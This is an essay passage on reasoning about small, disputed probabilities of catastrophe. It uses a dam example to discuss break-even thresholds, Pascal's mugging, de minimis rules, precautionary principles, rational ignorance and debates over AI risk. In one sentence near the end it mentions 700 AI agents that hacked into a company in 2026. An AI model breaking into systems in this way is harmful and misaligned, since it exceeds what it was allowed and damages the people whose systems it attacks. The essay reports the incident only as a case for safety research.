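The council can approve the $1 million repair without deciding which panel is right, because the dispute matters only to someone who is almost certain that Panel Two is. If the resident gives Panel One a weight of w, her probability is 0.1w + 0.0001(1 − w), which passes the break-even point of 1 in 5,000 when w is just over 0.1%. Both ways of pooling the panels' figures also give her a probability well above that point. The decision to empty the reservoir, however, depends on the pooling method, because the arithmetic mean is barely above the 5% break-even point and the average of the log odds is far below it.

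The formula treats a loss of $10 billion as ten thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 million. Someone whose house is her whole fortune may reasonably pay more than her expected loss to protect it, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. For her, the break-even probability is lower than the formula gives. The break-even probability rises if the precaution might not work, because r is then smaller.

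### Price's low bar

Since L is in the denominator, a danger that would do ten times as much harm has a break-even probability a tenth as high. A more disastrous failure must therefore be less probable before we can safely ignore it. Price thinks people often forget this in public debate because there is no catchy phrase for it, so he suggests "big bang, low bar".

Price mainly argues against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. He replies that we can attend to both, and that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the larger danger with enough certainty.

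His rule puts a heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss a danger than on those who would act against it. We can make a mistake by dismissing a real danger or by acting against one that doesn't exist. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent would be worse. Wrongly dismissing a threat to human survival would be worse than either of these mistakes, so Price thinks those who dismiss it have to show that their chance of being wrong is extremely low.

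The court example also shows that the burden of proof depends on C as well as L, which his slogan leaves out. Courts demand strong evidence because punishing an innocent person does serious harm. Price has a strong case when he asks people to take a danger seriously, since that takes little effort. A proposal to shut down an industry needs more evidence than a proposal to study it. But if the possible loss is large enough, little evidence is needed even for precautions that do great harm. A precaution that did as much harm as eight million deaths would break even at a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it completely removed a risk of eight billion deaths.

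Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. This figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and he doesn't say what would count as a "flight" for AI. It is also less strict than it sounds, since a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives.

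He considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. The second is Pascal's mugging, which we discuss after a case where physicists set the threshold too high.

### Kent and the particle collider

Physicists had assessed the safety of the collider in New York by the time it opened in 2000. Kent (2003) complains in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed to have seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe had to be before the collider could go ahead.

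The fear was that the collider might create a "strangelet", a particle of a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. One group used the rate at which stars explode to put it below 1 in 50 million. The other used the survival of the Moon, and its limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. As we saw, this second group had called an even weaker limit comfortable in an earlier draft. (Johnson gives that limit as 1 in 5,000, as Kent's paper did until 2015, when he corrected it to about 1 in 10,000.)

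Kent multiplies these limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 120 lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of 60,000. The leader of CERN's safety panel called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it as follows:

1. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people.
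2. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120.
3. Therefore, a risk that high would have been unacceptable.

The second premise relies on two principles from standard risk analysis. A community should dislike a gamble at least as much as a certain loss of the same average size, and the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death. People who prefer a tiny chance of disaster to certain deaths will reject the premise. But they would then have to explain why 50 million separate gambles are acceptable one at a time when together they would probably end the world. The first group made a related mistake when it said that its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

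The physicists had first claimed that the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough by itself, and Kent shows only that it was not. His argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk, so the true risk could have been zero. They also had theoretical reasons to think strangelets impossible, which Kent deliberately sets aside.

He also compares the limits with British rules for burying nuclear waste, under which the chance of an accident that kills about five people should be below one in a million per year. Scaling that limit to the number of people a strangelet would kill gives about one in a million billion per year, and including future generations makes it ten million times stricter. This comparison is less convincing than the argument about 120 deaths, because regulators may have chosen the strict rule for waste because it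 was cheap to meet, and Kent accepts that a collider's benefits might justify a looser limit.

Some people involved in the decision proposed an "asteroid test" instead, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of human extinction from an asteroid impact. Kent puts that natural risk at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. He objects that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally. He is right that one danger doesn't justify adding another. The natural risk can help people picture how small a probability is, but they still have to compare the new risk with what they gain by taking it.

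### Pascal's mugging

If even a one in a million billion chance can matter, people who invent large enough disasters could control what everyone else does. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes a mugger who asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to bring you $1 billion tomorrow. Handing over the wallet has a positive expected value if you think there is more than a one in a billion chance that he will keep his promise, and if you refuse, he can promise more.

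Price admits that his rule could seem to prohibit almost anything in the same way. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. His second answer is correct about the estimates we have seen. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is higher than many risks that people insure against. (The chance that one person's action would prevent the disaster may be tiny, which is a separate problem.)

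We could refuse the mugger by ignoring every probability below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He had found from mortality tables that a healthy man of 56 had about this chance of dying within a day, yet such men did not worry about it. Panel Two's estimate for the dam is also 1 in 10,000.

The philosopher Bradley Monton also defends a threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. One of his reasons is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each ending adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The total is infinite, so you should apparently pay everything you own to play a game that usually pays $4 or less. If you ignore probabilities below 1 in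 10^30, only the first 99 endings count, and Rethink Priorities puts the game's value at $99.

Monton points out that we live only once, so we may never make up for the losses from a series of bets that are good on average. This is a reason not to stake your savings on a tiny chance of a fortune, but a much weaker reason to ignore a tiny chance of disaster, because a cheap precaution won't ruin you if it proves unnecessary.

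We can also refuse the mugger without setting a threshold. Richard Chappell, whose case for caution we discussed earlier, thinks your credence in the mugger's promise should fall as the promise grows. If your credence falls at least as fast as the prize rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The same reply applies to someone who invents ever larger disasters without giving more evidence for them.

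### The objection from division

A thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, have about a 1% chance of producing at least one disaster. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold would ignore each danger, and therefore the combined 1% risk. Buffon's own example has the same problem, because a man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is high enough to justify making a will.

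Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that ignoring risks below a threshold, usually called "de minimis" risks, can lead us to ignore a person's certain death. Suppose a factory exposes each of ten million people to a one in a million chance of death. If its managers ignore each person's risk separately, they will ignore about ten deaths.

They could instead apply the threshold to the total, but then they would have to add each small risk to all the others before ignoring it, and people rarely have the information or time to do that. According to Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, the principle's defenders Aven and Seif reply that it is still useful in practice. It may save effort as a rough rule, but then we need some other way to tell when the effort is worthwhile.

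Even a single danger can fall below a threshold if we describe it in enough detail. Panel One could list a thousand ways for the dam to collapse, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that happens. Their probabilities add up to 10%, but if the panel divided them slightly more finely, each would fall below Buffon's threshold. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) makes this dependence on how we divide the possibilities one of his main objections to ignoring the improbable.

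Thresholds also cause trouble when we compare options. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* describes two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly increases the risk of cancer. If we treat that risk as zero, the paints are equally good, though everyone would choose the safer one. The paper raises the same objection to a newer theory that ignores outcomes because they would be abnormal, whatever their probability. We could break ties in favour of the safer option, but that would use the information we had decided to ignore.

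Cibinel (2023) argues that more precise versions of the threshold either let tiny chances of enormous prizes dominate again or produce circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Rethink Priorities offers a more limited defence, which covers vague credences but not known chances. Chappell imagines a billion actions that each independently reduce the risk of extinction from an asteroid by one in a billion. In a version that Rethink Priorities takes from the philosopher Petra Kosonen, each action is the firing of a missile that will probably miss. Each missile has a known one-in-a-billion chance of hitting, so if people fired a billion of them, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%. Ignoring these chances would be a disaster. With the mugger, we have no evidence to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities thinks we may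 sometimes round such a vague credence down to zero, because we could not use it to make a sensible decision anyway.

This handles both cases well but is less helpful with safety reports. If a panel puts the chance of a collapse at one in a billion, and the evidence is too vague to support that figure, the true risk might be much higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a mistake in the report can be far larger than the risk it gives. Vagueness is a reason to round down only when nothing suggests how the event could happen, as with the mugger.

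A better practical reason to ignore some small risks is that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, as Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) point out in *Neglecting Disaster*. This can set a threshold below which a risk isn't worth investigating. Suppose that investigating a danger to the resident's $500,000 house would take an evening that she values at $50. If the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000, the investigation isn't worth the evening, even if it would lead to a free and perfect precaution. For a danger to the whole town, the threshold would be far lower. She doesn't have time to investigate a thousand small dangers separately, but she can buy one insurance policy that covers many of them.

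### Rules that need no agreed probability

Some decision rules avoid the argument about probabilities by comparing only the possible outcomes. Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have.

Suppose the council can do nothing, pay $1 million for the repair or empty the reservoir. The dam may be sound, have a fault that the repair would fix, or have a fault that it wouldn't fix. The town's losses would be:

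| | Sound dam | Fault the repair fixes | Fault it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Repair | $1 million | $1 million | $10.001 billion |
| Empty the reservoir | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

Under maximin, the council should empty the reservoir, because the most it could lose by doing so is $500 million. If the council couldn't empty the reservoir, it should do nothing, since the worst outcome of a repair is losing both the town and the money spent on the repair. This seems absurd, because the repair might save everyone.

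Minimax regret avoids this result. If the council can only make the repair or do nothing, its largest possible regret is a wasted $1 million for the repair and almost $10 billion for doing nothing. If it can also empty the reservoir, its largest possible regret is $500 million for that option and more than $9 billion for either of the others, so it should empty the reservoir.

Neither rule's result changes if the chance of a collapse falls from 10% to one in a trillion. If the council can only do nothing or empty the reservoir, maximin requires emptying it at any cost up to $10 billion, as if a collapse were certain. Minimax regret requires emptying it at any cost up to $5 billion, as if the chance of a collapse were 50%. Under either rule, the council is therefore in effect using a probability that nobody believes in place of the disputed one.

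Under precautionary principles, we should protect against grave harm before we have established its probability. A version in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) requires people to phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. According to the article, others use the principle to set conditions on how people make decisions, or to guide what they should believe, without prescribing a particular choice.

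The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where maximin is reasonable. He borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds the last:

1. We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. We care little about what we might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes we consider are realistic.

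A collapse is unacceptable and both panels think it possible, so the dam meets the last two conditions. The first is doubtful if the panels have good records of similar dams. Whether the dam meets the second depends on the precaution. A town can easily give up $100,000, but not electricity that its hospital needs. Many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine, so Gardiner's principle gives more support to precautions that would preserve most of the benefits than to giving up the technology. His last condition excludes the cases of muggers and dropped pencils, but people who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible will also disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is realistic.

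The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes an anti-catastrophe principle for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators can't reliably judge its probability. He says they should pay special attention to preventing that outcome, but also consider what the precautions cost, prefer cheaper ones that work equally well, and count any new dangers the precautions create. His principle is easier to accept than maximin because costs can outweigh the case for a precaution, but for the same reason regulators often can't use it to decide what to do.

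### When a precaution is dangerous

Sunstein objects to stronger precautionary principles mainly because they prohibit every option, including doing nothing. If the town empties its reservoir, it may have no water to fight a large fire. A rule against any activity that might cause a catastrophe would then forbid the town from both keeping and releasing the water.

We can answer this by including the precaution's own danger in the break-even calculation. If the precaution has a probability q of causing a loss of H, its expected cost rises from C to C + qH, and the break-even probability becomes:

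(C + qH) / (rL)

Suppose the $100,000 repair involves drilling, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the dam collapse. That risk adds $100,000 to the expected cost and raises the break-even probability to 1 in 25,000. Both panels should still support the repair. If the chance of a drilling disaster were 1 in 10,000, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 4,500, and Panel Two should oppose the repair because, by its own estimate, drilling would add twice as much danger as the repair removed.

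The objection therefore defeats a rule that considers only one danger, but not precaution in general. It also applies to people who oppose precautions. Cowen could reasonably count the diseases that slower AI development would leave uncured, but he would have to give them probabilities too, and those are no easier to estimate.

### What people do with small probabilities

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. For probabilities of loss well above 1%, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, where the expected loss was four cents, people split into a group who bid nothing and a group who bid much more than four cents. When the experimenters raised the loss to $40, a similar split lasted through 50 rounds, so experience did not remove it.

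The people who bid nothing may have treated 1% as zero, as *High Stakes Decision Making* suggests. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of its explanations was that people refuse to protect themselves against losses below a certain probability. Some people therefore seem to use a much higher threshold than any philosopher has defended, since they would ignore a risk a hundred times as high as Buffon's threshold.

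The high bidders may have been thinking about the loss rather than its probability. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that people may pay almost the same to eliminate a frightening outcome even when the probabilities differ by a factor of 20 or more. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports an insurance experiment with larger sums and both exact and vague probabilities. When the experimenters made a vague probability a thousand times higher, people offered almost the same amount. Their offers depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

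The two dam panels' estimates also differ by a factor of a thousand. If the townspeople respond the same way, their support for a repair will depend more on whether the dam frightens them than on which panel they believe. The experiments were about losing money, and people may think harder about losing a town. But the results are a good reason to calculate a break-even probability before trusting a feeling that a risk is too small to matter.

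Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied how people prepare for disasters, looked for ways to make small probabilities easier to understand. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), he, Novemsky and Kahneman gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. People could tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one only when they had fairly rich information for comparison. Descriptions of situations with higher and lower risks helped them place the plant in between. The resident might learn more from hearing that Panel Two's figure is about the chance of tossing 13 heads in a row than from reading "0.01%".

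Another method is to give the probability over a longer period. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, note that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. (The chance of no flood in 30 years is 0.99^30, or 74%.) In six experiments with real stakes, people were more willing to pay for protection when they saw the longer-term figure. The effect remained after they had made repeated decisions and seen the results, though very long periods made people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

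The longer-term figure is useful to someone who plans to live in the house for 30 years, but she should compare it with 30 years of premiums. If a seller shows her the 26% chance of a flood beside the price of one year's insurance, the insurance will look like much better value than it is. Giving people the longer-term figure makes them more cautious, which is an improvement only if they were too careless before.

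### Dividing money among several dangers

A government has to protect people from several dangers at once, and surviving all but one of them may not be enough. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied whether people divide money sensibly in this situation. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

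(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a danger if we spend nothing on it, v is the amount we spend, and a is how much each unit of money improves that chance.

Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, and we can raise either the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%. Raising the first gives us a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the second gives us 3.2% (4% × 80%). The first improvement helps more, even though it adds only 5 percentage points and the second adds 40, because it more than doubles the chance it applies to and the second only doubles it.

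The best rule is therefore to spend first on the danger with the lowest ratio of s to a, because money spent there increases the chance of survival by the largest proportion. As we spend more on that danger, our chance of surviving it rises, and so does the ratio. When it reaches the next-lowest ratio, we should start dividing the money between the two dangers.

The 2,072 participants imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three dangers. They generally gave more to dangers that money could reduce easily, as they should, but spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers they were least likely to survive. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the choices in terms of survival instead of disaster. They also told one group how many times higher their chance of surviving each danger would be if they spent the whole budget on it. Neither change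 helped, and 59% of the second group failed a question checking whether they were following the task.

The participants were ordinary Americans spending imaginary money, so policymakers might do better. The chances of survival in the problems ranged from 1% to 99%, which makes the mistake look more important than it often is. If we have a 95% chance of surviving one danger and a 99.9% chance of surviving another, those chances are nearly equal, so the best place to spend is usually wherever money reduces the risk most. The mistake would matter much more to someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Elga and colleagues suggest giving decision makers several complete spending plans, each labelled with the total remaining risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication in their heads.

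## Whether being unable to act justifies disregard

A precaution can be well worth taking even if one person can't carry it out alone. The resident doesn't own the dam, can't repair it, and has only one vote among thousands, so she may decide that its condition is somebody else's problem.

The American writer Gertrude Stein (1947), in *Reflection on the Atomic Bomb*, took this attitude to nuclear weapons. The bomb concerns the people who invent it and the people who set it off, she wrote, but "nobody else can do anything about it", so everyone else has to go on living as usual. Her reasoning is a short version of the argument from inability:

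1. I cannot affect the danger.
2. Nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do.
3. Attention that changes nothing is wasted.
4. Therefore, I may disregard the danger.

The second premise is about action and the third is about attention, and neither bears on how likely the dam is to fail. Even if every premise is true, the resident is justified only in doing nothing about the dam and thinking about something else, not in concluding that it will hold.

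### Inability and probability

The chance of a collapse depends on the clay, the water and the people who look after the dam. If the resident breaks her leg and can no longer go to council meetings, the dam does not get any stronger.

Learning that nobody can act should often make a danger seem more likely. Suppose the dam has a 20% chance of collapsing if nobody repairs it and no chance if someone does. If the resident thinks there is a 50% chance that engineers can repair it, she should put the chance of collapse at 10%. If she then learns that they can't, she should raise it to 20%. Similarly, someone who says that nobody can control how companies develop AI has given up one of the main reasons for expecting it to go well.

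### "Ought implies can"

Philosophers call the second premise "ought implies can". A person ought to do something only if she can do it, so a resident who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning neighbour. Hardly anyone rejects the principle in simple cases, but it excuses less than people sometimes suppose.

The resident can't repair the dam, but that doesn't excuse her from reporting a leak, which she can do. She may also be able to do with others what she can't do alone. If it takes ten residents to move a tree that has fallen across the spillway, and nine are already pulling, she can't excuse herself by saying the tree is too heavy for one person. A night watchman who gets too drunk to raise the alarm can't appeal to the principle either, because he could have stayed sober.

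People also say "I can't" when they mean that they would lose too much by doing something. A resident who would lose her job if she criticised the dam's owner is still able to criticise him. It may be unreasonable to expect her to, depending on how much she would lose and how much good her criticism would do, whereas real inability would excuse her however high the stakes were.

So the argument applies only to someone who really can't affect the danger or protect herself from it. A person who can't make a collapse less likely may still be able to move out of its way.

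### What information is worth to the resident

Suppose the resident gives each panel an even chance of being right. She can move for $20,000, and if she stays and the dam collapses, she will lose $500,000. Her average losses are:

| | Panel One is right | Panel Two is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Stay | $50,000 | $50 | $25,025 |
| Find out which panel is right, then choose | $20,000 | $50 | $10,025 |

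Without more information she should move, because $20,000 is less than $25,025. If she could find out which panel was right, she would move only when it was Panel One, and her average loss would fall to $10,025. Finding out is therefore worth up to $9,975 to her, the difference between $20,000 and $10,025.

If an engineer could tell her which panel was right, but was correct only 80% of the time, his answer would be worth about half as much, or $4,980. If he was correct only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing. Even if he named Panel Two, she would still give Panel One a 40% chance of being right, and staying would cost her $20,030 on average, slightly more than moving, so she would move whatever he said.

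Now suppose that she can't move, insure her house or influence anyone else. Her average loss is $25,025 whether or not she investigates, so knowing which panel is right has no practical value to her. The argument from inability is correct about this, because information helps us make a decision only if it could change what we do.

Few people are in that position for long. The resident might be unable to move this year but able to next year, when her daughter leaves school. She might also have options she doesn't know about, such as a grant for people who want to leave the valley, and she will find out only if she pays some attention. People who believe they can't do anything often haven't checked whether that is true.

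### Downs and rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to politics. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argues that a person should acquire information only as long as the next piece is worth more to her than the time and money it takes. In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result. A voter who studies the parties' policies and corrects a mistaken choice will therefore almost certainly get the same government as before. Downs concludes that most citizens would be irrational to study politics in order to vote. Economists call this rational ignorance, which Cowen and Tabarrok define in their textbook as what occurs when being informed brings less benefit than becoming informed costs. (This is the same Tyler Cowen who argued about AI and the printing press.)

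Downs allows some exceptions. People may enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to persuade other voters or the government. Everyone also picks up some information without effort, by talking to friends or listening to the radio on the way to work. The resident can reasonably rely on this information for most dangers, since someone will tell her if the council orders an evacuation.

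A rationally ignorant voter has decided that learning about the candidates isn't worth her time, but that gives her no reason to think both are harmless. Similarly, a resident who has good reasons to stop reading about the dam should keep whatever credence she had when she stopped.

Downs did not think the results were good for everyone. When most voters are well informed, governments have to follow policies that serve the majority. Every member of that majority benefits, including those who are uninformed, so each person is tempted to leave the studying to others. He wrote that becoming well informed is "collectively rational, but individually irrational" for voters. Governments solve a similar problem with national defence by taxing everyone, but they can't force people to be well informed.

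Some people do find it worthwhile to study a policy, because their income depends on it. Downs uses this to explain why governments tend to favour producers over consumers, who are far more numerous. The dam's owner will read every line of a proposed safety rule, while ten thousand residents will each have sensible reasons not to. Their ignorance gives the owner more influence over the rule.

A town can partly escape this problem by hiring one person to do the reading for everyone. If ten thousand residents each pay $10 in tax, the town can hire an inspector for $100,000.

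### Parfit on very small chances

Downs counted only what a voter stands to gain herself. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, counted what everyone stands to gain. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, at a time when the country had about 200 million people. The expected value of voting for the better candidate is then:

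(average benefit per American × 200 million) / 100 million − cost of voting

The two large numbers almost cancel out, leaving twice the average benefit minus the cost. Suppose the better candidate's election would be worth $50 to the average American. Voting for her is then worth $100 to the country on average, although the voter's own expected gain is far less than a cent. Downs and Parfit can therefore agree about the chance of deciding an election but not about whether voting is worthwhile, because they disagree about whose benefits the voter should count.

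Parfit warns that the 1 in 100 million figure is hard to estimate, and in a one-sided election the true chance could be far smaller. But his reasoning also works for smaller electorates. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the $100,000 repair that would halve the risk of a collapse. Even if Panel Two is right, the repair saves the town $500,000 on average, or $400,000 after its cost. If the resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the vote, her vote is worth less than half a cent to her, but $40 to the town.

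Parfit was replying to writers who thought that utilitarians, who try to do the most good for everyone, should ignore very tiny chances. He agrees that we can usually ignore them when only a few people are at risk. It may be irrational to think about a one in a million chance of killing one person, but most of us would not want a nuclear engineer to ignore the same chance of killing a million people. He also distinguishes a tiny chance of a benefit from a tiny benefit. Someone might argue, wrongly in his view, that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, but nobody can plausibly argue that a tiny chance is no chance.

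When people say they can't affect a danger, they may mean that they have no effect or that they have a very small chance of a large effect. To tell which is true, we can ask what would happen if a million people did the same thing. A million ballots that arrived after the count had closed would change nothing, so a single late ballot has no effect, but a million ballots that arrived on time could easily change the result. If they did, then adding them one at a time would change it at some point, so at least one ballot must make the difference, and a voter who doesn't know which one has some chance of casting it.

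### Eight expected lives

The same calculation can make one person's efforts against a global catastrophe look very valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something will kill all eight billion people, and that a policy would cut this risk by a tenth. The policy would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, saving eight million lives on average. Someone whose efforts had a one in a million chance of securing the policy would therefore save eight lives on average. If those efforts took only a few evenings of letter-writing, they would be a very good use of the time.

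One objection is that somebody made these figures up. If the chance of securing the policy is one in a billion, the result falls from eight lives to 0.008, and if the policy doesn't work, it falls to zero. The letter-writer couldn't find out by observation which of these is right.

Invented figures can also be mistaken for evidence. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes how this happened to a figure from a British government review of the economics of climate change. The review used an assumed 0.1% annual chance of human extinction to explore how much weight to give future generations. A research group, the Global Priorities Project, later wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, and in a summary called it an "estimate". *The Atlantic* then told its readers that an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill them. The group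 published a correction after a blogger pointed out the mistake.

The one-in-a-million estimate is less arbitrary if we start with a group. If 100,000 people campaign for a policy and together raise its chance of success by ten percentage points, each adds one in a million on average. The ten points are still a guess, but we can compare the campaign with earlier ones, whereas nobody has a record of what single letters achieved. Someone who thinks the campaign is hopeless can redo the calculation with a lower figure. If the campaign raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each person adds one in a billion on average.

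Even so, the eight lives are too uncertain to compare directly with the known results of another good action. If the letter-writer could spend the same evenings teaching a neighbour to read, it wouldn't be irrational for her to do that instead. But the calculation does show that she would be wrong to treat her influence as zero merely because it is small.

### When nobody knows whether an action helps

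A policy might also increase the danger. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he thinks societies tend to overregulate technologies, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to be an exception. He is reluctant to campaign for more regulation because he thinks his efforts would probably push the rules even further past the best level.

Suppose the letter-writer's policy either saves eight lives on average or causes eight deaths. If she is 60% confident that it helps, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8, or 1.6 lives. At 50% it is zero, and below that she should oppose the policy. If the other 40% were the chance of no effect instead of harm, the expected benefit would be 4.8 lives. Doubt about whether an action helps or harms therefore reduces its expected value much faster than equal doubt about whether it has any effect.

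Some philosophers think the problem is worse, because an action's effects over centuries are so hard to foresee that we can't even say whether it is more likely to help or to harm. They call this cluelessness. One commenter discussing *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, objects that the argument would undermine every other way of making decisions too. This seems right at least about inaction. If the resident can't tell whether writing to the council will do more good than harm over the next thousand years, she can't tell whether staying silent will either, so cluelessness gives her no reason to prefer silence.

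The natural response is to learn more before acting. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* describes it as strange that trying to become less clueless should be no better justified than acting at random. But it also points out that learning can make matters worse for people who use a range of probabilities. Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin, and the resident has no idea how the council will vote, so her credence that it will approve the repair ranges from 0 to 1. The clerk then tells her that the coin landed heads if the council will approve the repair, and tails if it won't. Her credence in heads was one half but now ranges from 0 to 1, so someone who reasons this way might even pay not to hear what the clerk has to say.

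The resident wants to know whether an inspection would find cracks this year. That question, like most of what she has to decide, doesn't require anyone to foresee the next thousand years.

### Can anyone usefully work on AI safety?

The 2026 debate over Chappell's argument about AI included a disagreement about whether being unable to act justifies disregard. As recorded in *The basic argument for AI safety*, his critic fergusq judges causes by three tests that are popular among people who try to do the most good with their money. A cause should be important, meaning that a lot is at stake; tractable, meaning that extra effort would make progress; and neglected, because the first few people who work on a problem usually achieve more than the ten-thousandth.

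Fergusq thinks AI risk fails all three tests. It isn't neglected, because large AI companies, many other organisations and some governments take it seriously, and a huge amount of money goes into AI safety research. It isn't tractable, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist, so most of the research goes into unimportant sidetracks. Regulation has the same problem, since politicians don't know what technology they would be regulating, and a total ban on AI research would be harmful. Fergusq adds that failing these two tests would rule the cause out even if superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within ten years.

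Chappell defended his probabilities but said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment on whether it works. This leaves a gap in his case that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, because a danger can't warrant an investigation that would discover nothing.

David Mathers offered a partial answer to Fergusq, who is confident that today's AI has nothing to do with superintelligence. Other intelligent people disagree about this difficult question, and if there is even a small chance that today's systems are a step towards superintelligence, research on them may be useful. The 700 AI agents that hacked into a company in 2026 were real systems, and researchers can find out why they did it. Fergusq could reply that the lessons will not apply to a very different machine. That may be true, but nobody can be nearly certain of it.

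The two practical objections are also hard to reconcile. Fergusq counts the money spent on AI safety when arguing that the problem isn't neglected, then says that most of the research is worthless. If nine tenths of a town's inspectors are examining the wrong dam, the right dam is neglected, however large the total budget. Fergusq can hold both views only if no useful research is possible, which is a much stronger claim than saying that most current research is poor.

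Regulators also have options other than a total ban. A council considering a new kind of dam can require the builders to publish their tests before filling the reservoir, even if the council doesn't yet know the design.

Fergusq's argument about charity is stronger. Someone with $1,000 to give away should ask where it will do the most good, and a cause can be worth some of society's money without being the best use of hers. That is a reason to give the $1,000 to something else, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

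### Lewis, the Stoics and fear

A person can be entitled to stop worrying about a danger even if she should still do something about it. The best-known advice of this kind is *On Living in an Atomic Age*, in which the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948) told people frightened of nuclear war to live as they would have lived when the plague visited London almost every year, or as they already lived with cancer and road accidents. They had always been going to die, he reasoned, and scientists had only added one more way for it to happen. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be working, listening to music or bathing the children, "not huddled together like frightened sheep".

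Lewis's advice is about attention and fear. Bombs might break our bodies, he says, but they "need not dominate our minds". He doesn't say that the bomb is unlikely to fall, so his advice gives readers no reason to change how likely they think that is.

Lewis then considers the objection that the bomb might destroy civilisation as well as individuals. He answers that civilisation will end anyway, because physicists expect the universe to run down. One commenter on the essay objects that it matters a great deal whether humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. Lewis partly anticipates this. He writes that nobody on a ship certain to sink eventually would be indifferent to news that the boiler might explode now. He thinks only that people who already knew the ship was sinking would be less desperate. That is plausible, but they would still want someone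 to inspect the boiler.

The Stoics, a school of ancient Greek and Roman philosophers, based similar advice on what we control. Epictetus began his handbook by separating what is up to us, such as our judgments and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He taught that people make themselves miserable by wanting things they cannot control. The resident cannot control whether the dam collapses, so a Stoic would tell her not to let her peace of mind depend on it.

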